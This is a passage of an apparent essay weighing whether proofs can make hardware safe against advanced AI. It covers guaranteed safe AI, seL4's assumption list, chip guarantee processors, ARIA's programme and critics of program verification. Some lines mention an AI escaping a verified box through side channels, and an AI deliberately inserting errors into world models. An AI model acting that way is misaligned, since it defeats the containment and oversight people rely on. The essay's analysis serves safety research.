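The paper treats hardware in several ways, depending on the passage.

| Where hardware comes up | Hardware | Assumed or proven |
|---|---|---|
| General description of GS AI | Physical, hardware and software components around the AI | One guarantee covers them together with the AI |
| Example: running a data centre | "Cryptographically secured hardware" | Assumed, as part of the world model |
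| Example: self-driving car | The car's other components | Described by formal models, while monitors check the assumptions about driving conditions |
| Example: screening DNA orders | The synthesizer | Not mentioned, as the world model covers only how molecular structure relates to disease |
| Provably compliant systems | Sensors, actuators, memory and microprocessors | To be proven, for microprocessors from physics |
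| Provably compliant sensors | Private keys inside the device | To be proven: tampering leads to detection and erasure of the keys |
| Deployment | Backup systems | Must be trustworthy, and GS AI might help to build tamperproof hardware for them |

The DNA example would fail the paper's own criterion if the machine could ignore the screening result, though the examples are short sketches and the gaps in them shouldn't count for much. The passage on provably compliant systems goes further because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. The paper cites Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows.

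The two papers differ in what they require. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that security against a hostile AGI needs hardware with precise proofs, while the 2024 paper presents such hardware as a "complementary approach", one option among several. A machine built to Tegmark and Omohundro's stricter standard would count as GS AI with a Level 4 model of its hardware, but a GS AI system whose chips have only an audited description would not meet their standard. They also argued that proof is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. The 2024 paper accepts probability bounds, allows that other routes to a guarantee may exist, and recommends a portfolio that includes ordinary testing.

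Much of the remaining difference between the two papers is in emphasis. Both call for proofs that extend down to physics where feasible, and both use geofenced chips, kill switches and DNA synthesizers as near-term examples. The 2024 authors expect such devices to be useful even if the most ambitious parts of the agenda fail. The softer wording doesn't show that Tegmark or Omohundro changed his mind, since a paper with seventeen authors has to accommodate all their views, and Omohundro was still calling for provable hardware later that year.

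### Why a written assumption is worth having

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the complaint that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, any of which could be wrong. For example, a company that tests its AI model before release believes that the tests resemble what users will do, and a world model is a way to put such beliefs in writing.

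This applies to proofs about hardware too. The paper notes that even a perfect theory of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to observe. Similarly, the laws of physics do not determine what is inside a particular valve. A proof from those laws would replace the assumption "the valve stays closed below 1.0 volt" with assumptions about the stiffness of the spring, the strength of the magnet and the absence of cracks. Those may be better assumptions, because they also predict what happens in a cold room or after ten years of wear, but somebody still has to measure the spring. If every proof has to stop at some assumption, it seems reasonable to choose that assumption based on cost and threat, and to state it.

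Other branches of engineering already work like this. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge designers got there by calculating from stated loads and measured strengths of materials. They never proved that a given beam was sound. (Nobody was trying to outwit them, either.)

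Writing an assumption down also lets other people act on it. In safety-critical industries, developers have to list the assumptions behind their safety calculations, and a regulator can reject one. For example, if a synthesizer maker writes that "only trained staff can enter the room", the regulator can ask whether cleaners go in too.

A machine can check some assumptions while it runs. The paper suggests monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong and disabling the AI if they appear. The synthesizer could have a flow sensor behind each valve and cut power to the pump if liquid moves when the valve should be closed. Some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't just stop, so they need a trustworthy backup that brings them to a safe state. The sensor, the cut-off switch and the backup are also hardware with their own assumptions, although a power switch is much easier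 to inspect than a processor.

Proponents also argue that good enough models are possible because the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. Such an AI would have to predict the world, which would show that accurate models can exist. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the defenders' model has to cover every plan that might work. The AI's model may also be one that people can't read or audit. Critics have broader doubts about whether anyone can build such models.

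### How small errors add up

An assumption can also carry a probability. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose a specification covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If somebody proves that the system satisfies the specification within the model, the system satisfies it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

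The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it has been right so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε, so it is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof applies as long as the model is right at every step. The figure is a minimum because many errors in a model are harmless.

For small ε, the expression is close to e^(−εn). Take n = 1,000,000, which is about eleven and a half days for a machine that takes one step per second:

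- With ε = 10⁻⁹, the guarantee is about 0.999.
- With ε = 10⁻⁶, it is about 0.37.

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step (ε = 10⁻⁶) and the machine takes one step per second, the guarantee over eleven days is below 50%. Keeping it at 99% for ten years would require an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

The multiplication is valid only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that there has been none before*. If ε limits only each step's overall chance of error, errors at different steps might occur in different runs, and the guarantee is only 1 − nε. This makes no visible difference when ε = 10⁻⁹, but when ε = 10⁻⁶ it lowers the guarantee from 0.37 to zero.

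Testing or redundancy could justify an error rate like 10⁻⁹. If a device passes N trials without an error, one can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/N. Showing 10⁻⁹ therefore takes three billion error-free trials, or about five weeks with a thousand machines each running one trial per second. Redundancy requires less testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Two valves in a row that each stick open once in 100,000 uses would both stick open once in ten billion.

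All of this works for wear and accidents but works badly for an intruder, who can connect the laptop to both valves on the same evening. Factory trials give little evidence of how often somebody will break in, and an attacker who has found a flaw can use it at every step. One can still choose an ε for tampering, but it will be a judgement about locks, guards and motives.

The paper also suggests deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down unless someone verifies it again. This makes n smaller. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and one step per second, the guarantee for a single day is about 0.92. However, daily renewal reduces the total risk over a year only if the daily check can find a fault that has developed since the day before.

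### seL4's list

The operating-system kernel seL4 is the best example of a product whose makers state their assumptions in public. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In August 2026, the verification company Proofcraft (2026) finished proving that seL4 keeps programs from learning information without permission on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. Together with earlier proofs for AArch64, this means that a program attackers have taken over can't spread the attack to other programs. In the synthesizer, the software that connects to the internet could run beside the software that drives the valves, and a hacker who took over the first could not reach the second.

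The announcement states that the result holds under a published list of assumptions, and links to it. Besides untampered hardware that works as modelled and start-up code that leaves the kernel in the right state, the list includes roughly these assumptions that concern hardware:

- The short stretches of assembly code that enter and leave the kernel and operate the hardware directly are correct.
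- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one for address translations. Caches hold fast copies of data, and a stale copy could give a program access that the kernel has already withdrawn.
- No other device changes memory without the kernel's control. Network cards and disks often write to memory directly, so the system's builder has to switch this off, trust the devices and their drivers, or confine them with extra hardware.
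- For the confidentiality proof only, the hardware model includes every route by which information can flow. The project acknowledges that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

A customer can use such a list to choose hardware. If a circuit board has a network card that can write anywhere in memory, an engineer can see from the list that the proof does not cover that board and choose a different one. The statement about timing is especially useful because most vendors don't volunteer that one of their assumptions is untrue.

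The list makes clear to the customer that tampering voids the guarantee, but it doesn't make tampering any harder. Rowhammer is a worse problem because a program can make the memory violate its specification, so the attacker doesn't need physical access. Whoever deploys seL4 has to find out whether the machine's memory chips are vulnerable. Tegmark and Omohundro would say that a proof should answer this sort of question before the machine is switched on.

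### Proving only the guard

A middle position between proving all the hardware and assuming all of it is to prove one small guard and make everything dangerous pass through it. The idea goes back to a study that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force in 1972. It described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or a device against a list of permissions. The monitor must be always invoked, tamperproof, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The synthesizer's signature check could be such a monitor, but the laptop on the valve cable bypasses it. A small design makes a proof practical, and a proof about the whole controller can show that none of its software bypasses the check. That proof doesn't show whether anyone can bypass or alter the physical device, so the middle position still depends on one strong claim about hardware.

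In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple applied the same idea to AI chips under the name flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Their design adds a guarantee processor to each AI accelerator, the chip that does the heavy computation. The guarantee processor monitors how the accelerator is used and can enforce rules on that use, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering. The rules can change over time, hence "flexible", and the designers want the system to be open source so that rival countries can inspect it. The guarantee processor can be simple enough for a serious attempt at a proof, and the accelerator, which has tens of billions of transistors, doesn't need one. However, the guarantee processor can apply rules only to what it can observe, and the whole design depends on the enclosure.

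### ARIA's programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the main funder of the guaranteed safe approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple started the programme and is now its technical advisor, and Ammann has taken over as director.

The programme has moved away from its original 2024 goal, which was to show that advanced AI could be useful while working only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier that has to approve what the AI does, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should always work this way. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by making formal proofs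 much cheaper, and has moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building proof tools. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he expected many of the AI capabilities he had planned to fund to arrive anyway.

ARIA cancelled a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, though the projects it had already funded will continue to their planned end. This matters for hardware because the cancelled work would have required world models of real machines. The new focus is cybersecurity, where a developer can leave most of the physical world out of the model.

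ARIA's call for proposals of May 2026 openly limits its central claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. It argues that defenders can win there because they can specify and prove everything the code may do. It leaves social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised supply chains and physical side channels to other defenses. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost in place. The description of one sample project, a server for TLS (the protocol that secures web traffic), puts the operating system, the hardware and side channels out of scope.

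The same document contains a good argument for going further. Attackers can still target every layer below the verified one, and ARIA expects AI to make those attacks easier. It therefore wants proofs to extend from source code to compiled programs, then to the instruction set and eventually to the register-transfer level. This applies Tegmark and Omohundro's reasoning about the checker one layer at a time. Ammann's list of possible applications includes processors, cache coherence and firmware. These all involve proofs about digital designs, and the list doesn't include showing that a manufactured chip matches its design.

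By late 2026, ARIA had given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call requires each team to state its threat model, its trusted computing base and any remaining assumptions. In each eight-week cycle, teams build and verify for six weeks, an independent team of attackers spends a week trying to break the result, and the last week is for review. ARIA pays the attackers because a specification may be incomplete and assumptions may fail in use.

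Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mostly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme funds tools for auditing both. She also raises a problem that the 2024 framework leaves open. A regulator who receives a verified component from a vendor needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to that particular component. For software, the regulator can compare the files bit by bit. ARIA lists supply-chain security among the fields that might help with other components.

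## The case that proofs do not reach physical devices

A regulator can't check a chip against a theorem the way she can compare two software files bit by bit. Some critics think better tools won't change this, because a proof is the wrong kind of thing to settle a fact about a physical object. If they are right, the phrase "provably compliant hardware" is close to a contradiction in terms. The argument is older than AI safety, and computer scientists fought over it bitterly in the 1970s and 1980s.

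### A program on paper and a program in a machine

The philosopher of science James Fetzer made the argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), which appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine read across computer science. He was answering people like Tony Hoare, who invented one of the standard methods for proving programs correct and wrote in 1969 that one can in principle find out everything a program will do by pure deduction from its text.

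Fetzer replied that the word "program" has two meanings. It can mean an algorithm, a logical structure like a formula, and people can prove theorems about those. It can also mean what someone loads into a computer, which has physical effects such as changing voltages and turning pumps. People learn about cause and effect by observation.

One plus one is two, and no experiment could show otherwise. But a litre of alcohol poured into a litre of water gives slightly less than two litres, because the molecules pack together more tightly. Although the arithmetic is correct, the assumption that volumes of liquid add up is wrong, and people discovered that by measuring.

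Suppose a proof about a computer assumes that "after an ADD instruction, the register holds the sum". This is true by definition for an imaginary machine, but for the processor inside a DNA synthesizer it is a prediction, which a cracked wire could make false. Fetzer called a proof from definitions an absolute verification and a proof from predictions a relative one. Only imaginary machines can be verified absolutely, and a conclusion about a real machine is no more certain than the predictions behind it. He concluded that program verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee how a program performs, is not even a theoretical possibility.

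On this view, adding more layers of proof doesn't help, because a proof can only be about a formal description of the device, and nobody can prove that the silicon matches the last description.

Fetzer's article drew furious replies, including a 1989 letter in which ten computer scientists called it ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous, and criticized the editors for printing it. Their main complaint was that Fetzer had attacked a claim that people in the field didn't make. The complaint had some merit, since Hoare had written in the same 1969 paper that proofs of the program, the compiler and the hardware would give a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", which is a relative verification in Fetzer's sense. Other readers thought the field had invited the attack, including John Dobson and Brian Randell in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality*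 (1989).

### Proofs that nobody reads

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had attacked program proofs nine years before Fetzer, for a different reason. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, taught it, simplified it and used the theorem elsewhere without running into trouble, not because somebody has written out every logical step. They said a proof that a program is correct will never go through this process, because it is too long and dull for anyone else to read. They added that specifications of real programs are complicated and keep changing.

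Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program proofs, had already answered a conference version of the paper in *On a Political Pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. Leslie Lamport wrote to the magazine that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that a general election can't settle the question. Fetzer shared the paper's conclusion but also objected to its argument, because approval by colleagues can't make an invalid proof valid.

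In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro blamed the 1979 paper for setting computer science back by decades. That seems like too much blame for one magazine article. The labor that proofs require, such as the 27 person-years spent on seL4, is enough to explain why few companies attempted them.

AI has now made proofs easier to produce. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. No human needs to read those 180 million lines, because a small program can check them. The 1979 argument still applies to the theorem statements, though, since people have to read those and agree that they are the right ones to prove. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*,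 is very optimistic about the technology but still isn't reassured to hear that someone has formally verified a system, because people mean so many different things by "formally verified".

None of this affects Fetzer's argument. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and its result is the same whether or not a wire in the device is cracked.

### Viper

The dispute led to a lawsuit over a 32-bit microprocessor called Viper. Researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed it in the 1980s for uses where a failure could kill people, such as civil aviation and the control of nuclear power stations. John Cullyer and his colleagues intended from the start for it to be verified. They kept the design very simple, leaving out even interrupts, the signals that make an ordinary processor switch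 from one task to another.

The description of Viper had several levels. The top level specified the effect of each instruction. Below it, the major-state model gave the steps the chip takes to carry out an instruction, and the block model divided the chip into registers, an arithmetic unit and control logic. The lowest level listed the gates.

The Ministry funded Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, to connect the upper levels using a proof assistant called HOL. She completed a machine-checked proof that the major-state model meets the top specification. The block model was much harder, and she proved only part of what a full correspondence would need. Nobody produced a formal proof from the block model down to the gates. RSRE checked that step by a method it called intelligent exhaustion, splitting the circuit into pieces small enough to simulate on every relevant input.

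In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), Cohn wrote that logical reasoning applies neither to an actual device nor to its designers' intention. The designers can write down what they intend, but nobody can check that they did so accurately. The device is a physical object that people can observe and measure, but a proof relates two descriptions that lie between the intention and the device. She warned that the word "verified" must not give anyone a false sense of security.

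Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed Viper from the Ministry, was less careful in its marketing. It advertised Viper as the first commercially available microprocessor with a formal specification and a proof that the chip conformed to it. Sales were disappointing, and in 1991 Charter sued, alleging that the Ministry had misrepresented what the researchers had proved. The Ministry contested the claim. Charter went into liquidation a few months later, before the case came to trial, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

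Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the affair, found that experts disagreed about what counts as a proof. Some accepted only a derivation in formal logic. Martyn Thomas, who ran the British software company Praxis, objected that most of mathematics would then be unproven. On either definition, the advertisement was wrong about the physical chip, because the formal proofs stopped two levels above the gates and intelligent exhaustion stopped at the gates.

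The case is better evidence for Cohn's caution than for Fetzer's conclusion. The trouble arose because people described an incomplete chain of proofs as complete. Lee and Kang's proofs about a far more complicated processor suggest that engineers with today's tools could finish the part that Cohn left open, but they still couldn't prove the claim in the advertisement.

### What engineers have managed so far

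Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) revived the argument in the context of AI safety, in response to Tegmark and Omohundro and to the guaranteed safe AI paper. It focuses more on what engineers have achieved than on philosophy. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. Nobody proved anything about the descent or the transistors in the onboard computer. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

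Dickson's other main example is self-driving cars. Lives depend on them and companies have spent heavily on making them safe, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. He expects guarantees only about rough approximations of what a machine will do, and only over short periods. He adds that a proof about a physical machine would be worth so much money that, if it were remotely practical, we could easily name several.

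Omohundro, in his reply to Dickson, agreed with most of the specific points. He granted that the scarcity of such proofs is some evidence that they are difficult, but he thinks that much stronger attackers and AI that is good at mathematics are about to change both how much the proofs are needed and how hard they are to produce. His main answer is that engineers can design physical systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify whatever machines happen to exist. He compares this to software, where a designer can write a program so that its proof is easy, even though no method can verify every possible program. He expects a dangerous transition period while older machines not designed this way are still in use.

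This is a good reply to Dickson's examples. A car has to cope with every street and every pedestrian, whereas the synthesizer's controller only has to hold a valve shut until a signature check succeeds. Viper's designers left out interrupts to keep the chip similarly simple. Fetzer's point still applies, because a simple device is still physical, but a proof about it needs fewer assumptions, and an engineer can test them on a bench.

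Ammann replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is a sound abstraction. Her example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play in a simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to simulate, but the engineers found that approximating it with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She concedes that this simplification has no certified limit on its error. That makes it a weak example for her purpose, because the springs only have to be right on the shots the robot usually plays, and an error on any other shot only loses a point. A safety model also has to be right in unusual cases, because an adversary can seek out the ones where it is wrong.

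She has a better answer to the complaint about short periods. Suppose a capable but unverified program flies a drone, and a simple verified one stands by to land it. At each moment, the verifier only has to check that the simple program could still land the drone safely from wherever it will be two steps later. If it couldn't, the simple program takes over before the drone gets there. Engineers call this black-box simplex. Each check covers only a short period, but as long as the checks continue, the simple program can always land the drone safely. The scheme still depends on the drone measuring its position correctly and on the switch between the programs working.

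### Bodies and minds

Dickson's objections are strongest where harm depends on living things. He argues that predicting whether a new virus will hurt people would require physically simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require knowing its starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of a whole brain at that resolution would take up over a million petabytes.

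Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing Python programs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because nobody knows what all the DNA in a human does.

Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed a machine that works out which sequences are safe. People would decide that, for example through a biosafety board that lists the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to refuse any others. This is the same as the signature rule, and it answers the objection for the synthesizer. The objection still applies to the guaranteed safe AI paper, which did suggest a world model that relates molecular structure to disease.

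Ammann defends that more ambitious idea. She writes that one could show a virus can't infect people, without simulating a body, by showing that no pairing of a protein the virus encodes with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. The test is conservative and would also reject some useful gene therapies. She describes it as beyond current abilities. Even a perfect version would miss some dangers, such as a virus that harms people by destroying the wheat harvest without entering human cells.

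Critics and advocates now largely agree that such proofs can't cover human minds. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead people when nobody knows who will read or repeat it. Ammann agrees that natural language is too open for this approach, and she also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. She would use it for electrical grids, supply chains and verified hardware, where the science is solid. Commenting on her essay, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about urgent threats from near-future AI when asked why it matters, though he granted that these are often different advocates.

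This criticism is fair for much of the literature, but it is weaker against proposals for compliant hardware. A lock on a DNA synthesizer, for example, is a fairly closed system and guards against an urgent threat. The proposal is most plausible when the proof covers the lock and people still make the judgements about biology.

### Will AI supply the missing models?

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do most of the work. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would get better at finding proofs, but thought that writing accurate models of physical things would be harder. Experts have already spent millions of hours on physics and biology without producing such models. He argued that an AI as good as a human expert would therefore not be enough, and that the first AI good enough to help would arrive at the same time as the danger.

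Ammann replied that AI can help people write models as it already helps them write programs, by proposing parts of a model, suggesting changes and pointing out surprising consequences that reveal mistakes. Human experts would stay in charge and audit the result, because an AI that wrote the models alone could introduce errors, deliberately or not.

Dickson was right that proofs would come first, and they came faster than most people expected. The proofs in Anthropic's project cover the compiled code of 123 software libraries. Nothing comparable exists for valves or motors, and ARIA cancelled the planned call for such projects. An engineer still has to measure the valve, but an AI can now turn the result into an axiom and redo the proof with little effort.

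### Which machine is the proof about?

Dickson's last objection bears most directly on hardware. Suppose a buyer receives a DNA synthesizer with a flawless proof that a machine of a certain design can't make unapproved sequences. To know that this machine has that design, she would have to check that its wires and transistors match the ones in the proof, with no defects or back doors, which could mean taking it apart down to its smallest components. Anyone with that much access could also tamper with it. Dickson concludes that a guarantee about a physical device is worth little without intensive and continuous inspection. That would defeat the supporters' hope that anyone could check such a guarantee with hardly any need for trust.

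Ammann answers that a device could hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign a statement of which design it implements, so that a buyer or remote user could match the device to its proof. But the signature shows only that something holding the key produced it. A dishonest factory could put the same key into a chip with an extra circuit, and the signature would still be valid. Someone could also open an unaltered device and extract its key. Ammann accepts that the scheme works only if one can trust that the hardware has not been altered.

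The reply replaces a hard question about every transistor with two narrower ones, about who installed the key and whether anyone can extract it. This is progress for a regulator who oversees ten thousand machines, because she can inspect one factory closely and check the rest remotely. But Dickson's main point still stands, because inspection is still needed.

### Impossible or conditional?

The critics tend to run two claims together. One is that proofs about physical devices are impossible. The other is that they are conditional, so that they hold only if certain facts about the device are true. Write A for the assumptions about a device and φ for the property that somebody wants, for example that the valve never opens without a valid signature. If there is a proof of φ from A, every device that satisfies A also satisfies φ, and therefore

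P(the device satisfies φ) ≥ P(the device satisfies A).

Let A be the assumptions about a device from which a proof derives the property φ. Fetzer showed that the probability of A is never exactly 1 for a real machine, but neither his argument nor Dickson's prevents it from being close to 1. Suppose A consists of 20 assumptions and an engineer gives each a 1% chance of being false. Then φ holds with probability at least 80%, even if the assumptions tend to fail together. If better testing reduces each chance to 0.01%, this lower bound rises to 99.8%.

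The arguments support the claim that the proofs are conditional. They refute Tegmark's strongest wording, that the laws of physics can make a harm impossible, because the laws alone don't determine how someone built a particular machine. (Omohundro and his critics also disagree about how completely physicists know the laws.) But the arguments don't show that a proof is useless to the machine's owner.

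Whether a proof is useful depends on whether its assumptions are easier to check than its conclusion. For the signature rule they usually are, because the rule covers every message an attacker might send, which testing could never do, while the assumptions are mostly about gates, voltages and start-up states, which chip companies test every day. The opposite is true for harmful DNA, since a virologist can probably judge a sequence more reliably than anyone can judge a model of the human body. Hatfield-Dodds has cases like the DNA one in mind when he says that guaranteed safety only moves the problem around, because the audience still has to believe that the world model is accurate. He would rather people spent the effort on listing the threats and asking directly whether each is real.

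He also doubts that anyone can build a model that is both cautious enough to be sound and tight enough to be useful. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below a million degrees is sound, but too loose to help an engineer. He called the approach vaporware and asked to see a demonstration, even if it meant losing a bet he had made. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA was only starting to fund projects.

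One of his objections works only against the claim of an unconditional guarantee. He likes the idea of monitoring a system while it runs, but says monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring makes sense if the guarantee has conditions, because a monitor can check some of them, as the flow sensor behind the synthesizer's valve would.

Some advocates now present proofs as one layer of defence among several. In his October 2025 post *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on the subject, says that a proof can close the gap between an implementation and its specification but not the gap between the specification and the world. He describes formal verification as a slice of Swiss cheese, the safety engineers' image for a stack of imperfect barriers whose holes seldom line up. He thinks earlier position papers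 caused trouble by taking the opposite view, and he expects that a sufficiently powerful AI could still get out of a formally verified box through side channels. According to Dougherty, Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between specification and world than settle for layers of defence.

The proofs also don't cover people's behaviour. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who signed the 1989 letter against Fetzer, has argued for decades that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators, and that reliable components are not enough to ensure it. If a bribed official signs the smallpox genome, the synthesizer will make smallpox even though every theorem about it still holds.

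The 80% figure, like the error rates in the guaranteed safe AI paper, accounts for wear and random failures but not for an attacker, who needs to break only one of the 20 assumptions and will choose the easiest. Omohundro accepts that software proofs are enough only when attackers are limited to a machine's digital inputs. For physical attacks, he wants a model of the device itself and a proof that covers a stated class of attackers, which he acknowledges goes beyond today's common practice.

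## Treating the laws of physics as axioms

Anyone with the right tools can open a case or cut a wire, but nobody can create energy or send a signal faster than light. Omohundro wants proofs to exploit this. If engineers write the laws of physics as axioms, add a description of the DNA synthesizer, and prove that its valve stays shut, the result binds every attacker who obeys physics, however clever. They need a proof of the form

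Laws, Device, Attacker ⊢ Safe

"Laws" contains the equations of physics. "Device" describes what the machine is made of and how its parts fit together. "Attacker" states the limits on what the adversary can do to the machine, such as how much energy they can deliver. As before, ⊢ means that the claim on its right can be proved from the claims on its left.

### A proof about a spring

In the 2024 discussion of Dickson's essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that even three bodies attracting one another by gravity soon become unpredictable, so nobody can calculate far ahead what a complicated machine will do. Omohundro answered that a proof doesn't require simulation, and gave the example of a weight on a spring.

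Suppose a 1 kg mass slides without friction on a spring with a stiffness of k = 100 newtons per metre. Somebody pulls it 0.1 m from its resting position and lets go. The only axiom is the law of motion,

m·a = −k·x

where x is the position and a is the acceleration. Writing v for the speed, define the energy as

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The rate at which E changes is mva + kxv, which equals v(ma + kx). The axiom makes the bracket zero, so E never changes. At the moment of release v is 0, so E = ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 joules. The first term of E can't be negative, so ½kx² never exceeds 0.5 joules, and

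|x| ≤ √(2E/k) = √(1/100) = 0.1 m.

The mass never passes 0.1 m, however long one waits, and the proof doesn't require calculating its position at any particular moment.

Suppose the mass is a bolt, and a door unlocks if the bolt moves past 0.12 m. The theorem implies that the door stays locked, but it assumes that nobody touches the bolt. An attacker who adds 0.5 joules, about the energy it takes to lift a kilogram by five centimetres, raises the total to 1 joule. The bound becomes √(2/100), or about 0.14 m, which no longer guarantees that the door stays locked. Adding 0.22 joules is enough for the bolt to reach 0.12 m.

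The engineer can repair the proof by adding an axiom that the attacker delivers less than 0.22 joules. That axiom is a claim about walls, guards and the attacker's equipment. It doesn't follow from the laws of physics, and the theorem is only as good as the claim. Small pushes also add up. On a frictionless spring, a thousandth of a watt delivered in time with the swing adds 0.5 joules in a little over eight minutes. The limit therefore has to cover the total energy arriving by every route, including routes the designer didn't think of, such as the one Rowhammer uses. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any piece of hardware.

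### How well physicists know the laws

A proof from physical laws also depends on the laws being correct. Omohundro told Dickson that people already have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws, relying on an argument by the physicist Sean Carroll.

Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that the Core Theory accounts completely for the particles and forces behind everyday life, including chemistry, biology and technology. The Core Theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for places where gravity is weak. He excludes the early universe and the surroundings of black holes and neutron stars from this claim.

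His argument depends on the Core Theory indicating the range in which it applies, which older theories did not do. Newton's law of gravity doesn't indicate where it fails. Astronomers learned from Mercury's orbit that it goes wrong when gravity is strong, and it might equally have gone wrong for very weak gravity or for fast objects. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, meaning that it describes events up to a certain energy and accounts for the effects of anything at finer scales through a few numbers in its equations.

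According to Carroll, the Core Theory could be wrong within that range in two ways. The known fields might behave differently than physicists think, but a difference large enough to matter would break principles that experiments have tested very closely. Or there might be unknown particles, but any interaction that lets a particle push on ordinary matter also lets collisions of ordinary matter create that particle. Accelerator experiments should therefore already have found any particle with a noticeable everyday effect. Any undiscovered particle must be too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to matter in that range.

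In the LessWrong discussion, Omohundro gave the limit as 10¹¹ electronvolts, about the highest energy that accelerators have explored thoroughly. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through one volt.) Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, so the limit is at least ten billion times higher. It applies to collisions between individual particles. A thrown cricket ball has more total energy, but that energy is spread over roughly 10²⁵ atoms.

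Frank Wilczek, the physicist who named the Core Theory, similarly writes in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that the theory's equations have passed tests far more accurate and extreme than engineering requires. Carroll says explicitly that he offers good reasons but no proof. He also calls it ludicrous to think that anyone understands the higher levels, because knowledge of particles helps little with psychology or economics.

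One critic in the discussion offered to bet, at high odds, that some common experience depends on physics nobody understands, such as the interaction between gravity and quantum theory. That example looks weak. *Quantum General Relativity and Effective Field Theory* (2022) explains that physicists can calculate quantum corrections to gravity at ordinary energies, and that the corrections are small. The critic also mentioned cosmic rays, which reach the ground every day, sometimes with enormous energies. Omohundro replied that most of them are between 10⁶ and 10⁹ electronvolts, and that the rare ones above the limit would be extremely hard for an attacker to produce. The Large Hadron Collider needs a 27-kilometre ring of magnets to reach about 10¹³ electronvolts.

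This answer adds another limit on the attacker, who must not be able to push the device outside the range where the theory holds. Dalrymple and colleagues agree and would write this requirement into the specification. The limit is easy to accept, because an attacker with the equipment to create such conditions, such as a particle accelerator, would have easier ways to open the synthesizer's valve.

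### Nobody derives ice

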